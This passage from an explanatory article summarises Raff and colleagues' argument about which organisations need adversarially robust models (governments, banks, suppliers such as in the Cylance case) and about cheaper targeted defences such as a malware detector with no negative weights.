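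### Who should still pay for robust models

Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other financial institutions, and for companies whose models become part of customers' products. Foreign states have the resources to try many methods against a government at once, and banks face constant attacks because successful attacks pay so well. In the break-even rule, governments and banks both have a high r, and banks probably also have a high p.

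Suppliers have a different problem because an attacker may have a copy of their model, as in the Cylance case. Many of the defences outside the model do nothing against such an attacker, and one successful change to an input may work against every customer.

Hospitals are not on the list because, according to Raff and colleagues, criminals can currently make more money from them with less effort by using ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays, than with perturbation attacks.

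Even companies on the list don't need to make every model robust. Raff and colleagues advise them to first catalogue their models and the plausible attacks on each, then work on the riskiest. They also say that a defence designed for a specific problem can be stronger and cheaper than a general one. For example, Raff helped develop a malware detector with no negative weights, so adding harmless text to a file can't lower its malicious score. This blocks the kind of change used against Cylance, however large the change is.

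The insurer in the X-ray example is a financial institution, but its r may be below 1 because a successful fraud costs it one unnecessary payment, while an ordinary error could deny treatment to a sick patient. A robust model that made more of those ordinary errors would be a poor choice, especially since the insurer can identify every clinic and have a radiologist check a random sample of claims.
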